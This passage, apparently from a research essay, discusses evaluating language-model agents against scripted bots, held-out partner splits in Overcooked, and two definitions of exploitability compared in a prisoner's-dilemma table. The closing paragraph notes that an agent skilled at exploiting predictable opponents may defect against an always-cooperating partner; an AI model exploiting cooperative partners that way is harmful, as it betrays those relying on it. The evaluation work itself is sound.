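Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones might do considerably better. Some other recent studies use different bots, so their scores can't be added to this comparison. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), for example, uses 15 bots that 411 people had already played. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025), Hypothetical Minds, the language-model agent that Cross and colleagues had tried in Melting Pot, did worse than chance against a bot with a simple copying pattern that people easily detect.

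### From rock-paper-scissors to cooperation

The held-out experiment would also work unchanged in a test of cooperation. An evaluator with 20 scripted Overcooked partners could train an agent with 15, test it with the other five, and repeat this with different splits. The gap between the agent's scores with the training partners and with the held-out partners would show how much of its success depends on knowing the scripts. The argument about lower bounds also applies, because a roster of partners may not include the one an agent would handle worst.

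The aggregate score needs more care because exploitability has two definitions. Lanctot and colleagues define it as the most an opponent earns, while Hennes and colleagues define it as the player's own lowest score with the sign reversed. The definitions give the same number in rock-paper-scissors but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can gain at once. The table applies both to the ten-round matches against the five classic strategies.

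| Agent | Average score | Own lowest score | Highest co-player score | Aggregate using own lowest score | Aggregate using co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 24.0 | 0 | 50 | 24.0 | −26.0 |
| Always defect | 23.6 | 10 | 10 | 33.6 | 13.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25.8 | 9 | 30 | 34.8 | −4.2 |

Tit-for-tat ranks first under one definition, and always-defect ranks first under the other. The second definition counts the 30 points that partners earn by cooperating with tit-for-tat as losses for tit-for-tat. In Overcooked, where both cooks receive the same reward, this definition would subtract the agent's best result from its average. Lanctot and colleagues suggest testing agents with populations of bots in Overcooked and Hanabi too, but warn that other games may need other measures.

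Exploiting a predictable opponent is good play in rock-paper-scissors, but in a test of cooperation it may be exactly what worries the evaluator. An agent that notices that rockbot always plays rock can respond with paper 999 times, and the same skill can lead it to defect in every round of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always cooperates.
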